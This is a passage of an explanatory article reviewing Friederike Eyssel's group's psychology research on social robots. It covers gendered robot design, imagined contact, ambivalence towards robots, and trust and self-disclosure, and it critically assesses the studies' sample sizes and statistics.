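Grassini and Guidi also found that participants saw a robot as somewhat more human when its masculine or feminine looks matched its stereotypically masculine or feminine personality. With the feminine personality, the feminine-looking robot scored 2.48 for human-likeness and the masculine-looking robot 2.17. The corresponding difference for the masculine personality narrowly missed statistical significance. Designers who want a robot to seem human would therefore have some reason to follow the stereotype, though all of these scores are low.

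Faces alone may be a weaker cue than the 2012 experiment suggested. Reina and colleagues had 359 men, women and non-binary people rate nine computer-generated faces that were masculine, feminine or gender-neutral. The face's gender by itself had no significant effect on how agentic or communal it seemed. Participants' attitudes, such as hostile sexism, mattered more, which agrees with what Bernotat and colleagues found for bodies. However, these faces belonged to digital avatars, and Flobi's long hair was a much more obvious cue than subtle differences in facial features.

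### Pictures, short encounters and students

Participants in the Armin study and the hair experiment judged pictures. Pictures give researchers control, but they also make small cues unusually important. A robot in the room moves, makes noise and gets things wrong, so its name or hairstyle is one detail among many.

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports two online experiments in which the way researchers introduced a robot and the way it behaved both influenced how much of a mind people attributed to it. These effects disappeared when people worked with a real NAO robot on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. The Armin experiment varied only how researchers introduced the robot, so its result may not hold when people meet a robot in person.

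Gender effects also occur when people interact with a real robot. In one experiment, 40 people worked on a task with a NAO robot that gave them feedback. The robot's behaviour seems to have mattered more than its male or female name and voice, which set off no stereotypes. Its personality did, and on a stereotypically male task people trusted the robot with the male personality more and thought it more competent.

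Even a real encounter in a laboratory is usually short, and most participants have never met a social robot before. Many of their expectations come from films and other media. Their first impression matters for whether they will buy a robot or agree to try one, but it is a much weaker guide to what they will think after three months, when they know what the robot can and cannot do.

The samples were also small. Grassini and Guidi calculated that they needed 300 people for a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect, although they were comparing six groups. Eyssel and her colleagues had 60 students in the hair experiment, 78 in the Armin and Arman experiment, and 45 participants in the minimal groups experiment. Experiments of that size reliably detect large effects but often miss small ones, and they tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

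Students are younger and better educated than most of the people who might one day have a care robot at home. Recruiting participants online only partly solves this problem. Grassini and Guidi's participants were 20 to 72 years old, with an average age of 34, but the researchers caution that people who sign up for online studies tend to like technology more than the general public does.

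## Research since 2015 on attitudes, trust and ethics

Since Eyssel became a full professor, her group has paid more attention to how people feel about living with robots and whether those feelings can change. Younger researchers are the first authors of most of these papers. Ricarda Wullenkord has studied ways to improve attitudes towards robots, and Julia Stapels has studied mixed feelings about them. Dimitri Lacroix works on ownership and trust. Angelika Augustine, who previously published under the name Penner, studies what people are willing to tell a robot.

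Some of this work came from larger projects funded by the German research ministry. In VIVA (2018 to 2021), Eyssel and Stefan Kopp led Bielefeld University's work on the dialogue system and user studies for a companion robot meant to inspire trust and liking. According to Bielefeld University, Eyssel also managed the social psychology subproject of poliTE (2017 to 2020), a project that examined what makes an assistance system's behaviour socially appropriate. Jasmin Bernotat studied how people's feelings, personality and commitment to technology affected their experience of a smart apartment with a robot.

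### Imagined contact

A pleasant meeting with a member of an out-group can reduce prejudice, but such meetings are often hard to arrange. In studies of imagined contact, participants instead briefly imagine a pleasant encounter with someone from the other group, then answer questions about that group. Researchers hope that this works as a rehearsal and makes a real encounter seem less daunting.

Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt have tested imagined contact with both human groups and robots. In *Cooperation makes it happen*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and Seidel (2013) asked 87 people to imagine a neutral, a positive or a cooperative interaction with an out-group member. Those who imagined cooperating showed more empathy and trust towards the out-group, and less prejudice and anxiety, than the others. The difference seems to come from how good the imagined encounter felt.

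Imagined contact is also a natural method to try with robots, because people can treat a robot as a member of an out-group and few have the chance to meet one. In *The mental simulation of a human–robot interaction*, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012) reported that imagining an interaction with a robot improved attitudes and reduced anxiety.

Wullenkord's later experiments make the technique look less reliable. In *Improving attitudes towards social robots using imagined contact*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2014) asked participants to imagine a restaurant scene with a robot, a human or a technical device in as much detail as they could. Imagining the robot had no effect on any measure. Participants who imagined a human were more positive about a robot prototype, and more willing to have contact with it, than those who imagined a device.

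Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest several explanations. Attitudes may already have been too favourable to improve much, or a restaurant scene may be easier to picture with a human. Thinking about a human may also have led participants to draw on their knowledge of people and apply it to the robot. This last explanation fits Eyssel's earlier work on anthropomorphism, but it would mean that the robot in the imagined scene contributes little.

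Wullenkord, Marlena Fraune, Eyssel and Selma Šabanović next tested real as well as imagined contact in *Getting in touch* (2016). They had people look at or touch a NAO robot, or imagine doing so, and compared them with people who had no contact. Nearly every kind of contact reduced negative emotions. But among participants who already had negative feelings about robots, contact sometimes made attitudes worse. This is a serious problem for the technique, because these are the people it is supposed to help.

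In *Imagine how to behave*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2019) tested the idea of rehearsal more directly. Participants imagined a task with a robot and then did a real task with one. When the two tasks were similar, participants rated the interaction as better and behaved more socially towards the robot. After the researchers controlled for other differences between participants, those given similar tasks still showed more social behaviours but no longer spent more total time on them.

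This result is the most useful one for anyone introducing a robot, because it covers what people did as well as what they said. It suggests that a care home should ask residents to imagine the specific thing they will do with the robot, such as asking it for a glass of water, rather than a pleasant chat. However, the experiment compared two kinds of imagining, so it does not show that imagining a robot works better than doing nothing beforehand.

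### Taking the robot's point of view

Wullenkord and Eyssel also tried a method from diversity training. In a classic experiment, people wrote about a day in the life of an elderly man in a photograph, with some trying to see the day from his point of view and others trying to avoid stereotypes. Taking another person's perspective usually reduces prejudice, but trying to suppress a stereotype can bring it to mind more readily.

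In *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) replaced the man with the robot NAO. Each of 55 participants wrote about the robot's everyday life from its perspective, while avoiding stereotypes, or without further instructions. One participant wrote as a robot whose owner, Tobias, had lost interest within minutes and put it back in a dark corner.

The people who avoided stereotypes had the lowest anxiety about robots, at 2.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.53 for those who took a robot's perspective and 3.63 for those without instructions. Wullenkord and Eyssel had expected perspective-taking to work best. They conclude that it backfires, and suggest that imagining oneself as a machine may be unpleasant because it amounts to dehumanizing oneself.

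The evidence that perspective-taking backfired is weak, since the perspective-takers were no more anxious than the people given no instructions. The claim rests mainly on changes over time, as anxiety rose slightly among the perspective-takers but fell in the other two groups. This difference in trends was borderline significant (p = .055), and weaker still (p = .084) after controlling for factors such as experience with robots. Liking for robots also fell among the people given no instructions, so a drop in liking cannot be specific to perspective-taking.

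The evidence that avoiding stereotypes helps is somewhat stronger, but each group had only 17 to 20 people. Wullenkord and Eyssel also measured several other attitudes and found no effect on them. With so many measures, one or two differences can easily arise by chance. An employer could reasonably conclude that perspective-taking exercises are unproven for robots, but not that they are harmful.

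### Ambivalence

All of these experiments treat attitudes as something that can move from negative to positive. Stapels, who wrote her dissertation on ambivalence towards robots, argues that this leaves out people who feel strongly both ways. Surveys often ask for a single rating between "negative" and "positive", and people who are torn and people who do not care will probably both choose the middle.

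Suppose three people rate robots from 1 to 9. Anna thinks a robot would greatly help her elderly father, but dreads having a camera moving around his flat. Ben has no strong views, and Clara is enthusiastic. The researchers ask each person for one overall rating, then for separate ratings of the good and bad sides.

| Person | Overall rating | Positive side (P) | Negative side (N) | Ambivalence score |
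|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clara | 8 | 8 | 2 | −1 |

The score is the average of the two separate ratings minus the gap between them, or (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. Clara's average is 5 and her gap is 6, so she scores −1. Anna and Ben give the same overall rating, but Anna's score is four times as high. Psychologists call what this score measures objective ambivalence because they calculate it from the opposing evaluations. Subjective ambivalence is how torn people say they feel.

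In *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) compared robots with staplers. Forty-five people, nearly all of them students, rated both on nine-point scales. The overall ratings were almost identical, at 5.89 for robots and 5.80 for staplers. But subjective ambivalence was 5.70 for robots and 2.99 for staplers, and objective ambivalence was 4.31 for robots and 2.34 for staplers.

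The study supports its point about measurement well, because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and the differences in subjective ambivalence were large enough for a small sample to detect. It also casts doubt on surveys that describe the public as neutral about robots based on an average answer near the middle.

The comparison with a stapler is less informative about robots in particular, because most things that matter to people, such as cars or smartphones, would probably evoke more mixed feelings than a stapler. Robots also scored higher on arousal, which Stapels and Eyssel interpret as an emotional consequence of ambivalence. But the scale ran from "boring" to "exciting", and people may find robots more exciting than staplers without feeling any conflict.

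Stapels and Eyssel think the distinction should change how people promote robots. Someone who is neutral may want to hear more about what a robot can do, but someone who is torn already knows the advantages and needs an answer to a specific worry, such as who can see the robot's camera images.

Stapels and Eyssel looked for the sources of these feelings in *Robocalypse? Yes, Please!* (2021), using the VIVA robot, which then existed only as a concept and pictures. The 163 students in the analysis read about coming home to it. In one version, the robot waits to hear its name and plays music on request. In the other, it detects the user's nod, greets them and suggests music. The researchers expected the more autonomous robot to arouse more ambivalence because it would be both more helpful and harder to control.

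Autonomy made little difference to ambivalence, and objective ambivalence was about the same in both groups. Subjective ambivalence was 4.27 for the more autonomous robot and 3.96 for the other on a seven-point scale. This difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for technology commitment, which is how willing and able people feel to use new technology.

However, the students barely noticed the difference in autonomy. They rated the more autonomous robot 4.55 for autonomy and the other one 4.18, a much smaller gap than in the pilot study. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about robots that make important decisions by themselves, since suggesting a playlist is not very different from playing one on request.

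The students' own lists of hopes and fears are more informative. Help with everyday tasks was the most common hope, with 241 mentions, followed by companionship with 92. Among the fears, most of which would apply equally to a smart speaker, privacy and data security came first with 143 mentions, ahead of becoming dependent on the robot (81) and technical trouble (77). Only 22 entries concerned a threat such as the robot becoming dangerous.

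Only 43 of the 163 students wanted to live with VIVA, although 121 were willing to meet it in another study. The odds of a student not wanting to live with it were 1.45 times as high for each additional point of subjective ambivalence, meaning how torn the student felt. This is a correlation, so it is unclear whether feeling torn puts people off. But it suggests that a middling attitude can hide a reason for not buying a robot.

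Asking people whether they feel torn may prompt them to look for reasons to feel that way. In *Torn Between Love and Hate*, Stapels and Eyssel (2024) therefore added less direct measures, recording response times and mouse movements in four experiments with 411 participants in total. A cursor path that bends towards "negative" on its way to "positive" may indicate a conflict.

People again reported more ambivalence about robots than about things that arouse clearly positive or negative feelings, and they took longer to evaluate robots. Together, these results are good evidence that people have mixed feelings about robots. Mouse movements were inconsistent across the experiments, so mouse tracking is not yet a dependable way to measure this ambivalence. Differences between individuals seemed to matter little, which makes the role of technology commitment in the VIVA study less certain.

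### Ownership, trust and confiding in robots

Lacroix has studied whether people trust a robot more if they have helped to shape it. The proposed explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. A person who has chosen a robot's voice and manners may come to see it as partly their own work, and so trust it more.

*I Designed It, So I Trust It* (2022), by Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel, is about how customizing a robot influences ownership and trust. *Pimp my language!* (2023), which they wrote with Jonathan Schober, is about how long people spend customizing the robot. Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel have also argued that researchers should distinguish customization, in which the user makes the changes, from personalization, in which the system adapts itself to the user. If ownership depends on the user's own effort, a robot that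 learns its owner's preferences may be just as convenient but less trusted.

People's trust in something they have made is not necessarily deserved. Choosing a robot's voice, for example, does not improve its medical advice. If customization does raise trust, manufacturers could use it to make people comfortable with a robot they ought to check more carefully.

Any such test also depends on a good measure of trust. In 2024 Lacroix, Wullenkord and Eyssel called on the field to develop and validate new instruments. The group's own VIVA study illustrates the need. In it, Stapels and Eyssel measured cognitive trust and affective trust, which here meant trust in the robot's good intentions. The two scales had internal consistencies of .65 and .67, the second only after the researchers dropped a question. Internal consistency indicates whether the questions on a scale measure the same thing, and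 researchers usually want at least .70.

Questions written for relationships between people do not always make sense for machines. For example, one of the remaining questions was whether the robot would be interested only in its own advantage. Someone who thinks that robots have no interests will disagree, and so appear to trust the robot's good intentions.

Augustine's research is about self-disclosure, or telling someone personal things. Eyssel had begun to study it in human-robot interaction by 2017, with Wullenkord and Verena Nitsch. In *Germ-Free Robotic Friends* (2022), Augustine and Eyssel reported that loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to confide in robots. This fits Eyssel's earlier finding that lonely people see robots as more human, and a correlation in the VIVA study, where lonelier students had more affective trust in the robot but no more cognitive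 trust. The lonelier students may have found the robot more comforting without thinking it more competent.

A robot confidant seems to have the advantage that it won't gossip to colleagues, but it may record what it hears and send it to a company. Privacy was the students' most common worry about VIVA. Stapels, Augustine, Niels Diekmann and Eyssel examined this conflict in a 2023 paper on how a robot's privacy settings affect people's attitudes and willingness to disclose. Augustine and Eyssel then compared the motives and risks of confiding in robots and in humans. Augustine also worked with Lacroix on a 2025 paper about whether psychological ownership of a robot affects how much people tell it.

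### Positions on method and ethics

In *An experimental psychological perspective on social robotics* (2017), published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Eyssel argued for studying robots with psychological experiments. Stapels and Eyssel give a practical example of what psychology can contribute in their work on ambivalence, where they advise robotics researchers to split questions that run from "nice" to "awful" into two, one about the positive side and one about the negative.

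Stapels and Eyssel also believe that robots can help psychologists study prejudice. Racism and sexism have long histories, which make it hard to isolate the effect of being in an out-group, whereas robots are a new out-group that people know little about. The comparison is imperfect because people already have ideas about robots from decades of films, and a worry about hacked cameras is a reasonable concern about a product rather than a prejudice.

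In 2020 Eyssel, Megan Strait, Bernotat, Šabanović and others published a three-site reproduction of the joint Simon effect with the robot NAO. In the Simon task, people respond faster when a signal appears on the same side as the key they must press. This advantage largely disappears when a person handles only one of the two keys, but returns when a partner sits beside them and handles the other. Psychologists often take its return as a sign that people keep a partner's part of the task in mind, and using a robot as the partner lets them test whether people do the same with a machine.

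Such an experiment is harder to reproduce with robots than with questionnaires, because the robot has to behave the same way at every site. Members of the team published a paper in 2018 on how to run the same robot experiment at distant sites, and in 2021 they described the project as a case study in reproducibility. The project is a good example of researchers checking findings in their own field, but it tested an effect from basic psychology. Research on imagined contact has had mixed results and would benefit from the same kind of test.

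In 2019 Eyssel published *Sex and gender analysis improves science and engineering* in *Nature* with Cara Tannenbaum, Robert Ellis, James Zou and Londa Schiebinger. As the title indicates, they argue that researchers get better results if they examine whether sex and gender make a difference. Eyssel's group has not always done so. In the stapler experiment, 35 of the 45 participants were women. Stapels and Eyssel did not aim for a balance because they expected the same effect in all genders, but they recommend that later studies consider possible differences.

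Wullenkord and Eyssel reviewed societal and ethical issues in human-robot interaction in 2020. Eyssel, Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck have since studied whether people who see a mind in a robot are more inclined to grant it a right to protection, and whether the abuse of chatbots is related to how human the chatbots seem. None of the titles that Bielefeld University lists for 2018 to early 2025 mentions AI risk or alignment.

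Keijsers and Bartneck also co-wrote the textbook *Human-Robot Interaction* with Eyssel. Its six authors work in New Zealand, Belgium, Germany, Japan, Italy and the United States. Carl Hanser published a German edition (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) and presents the book as the first broad overview of the many disciplines that contribute to the field.
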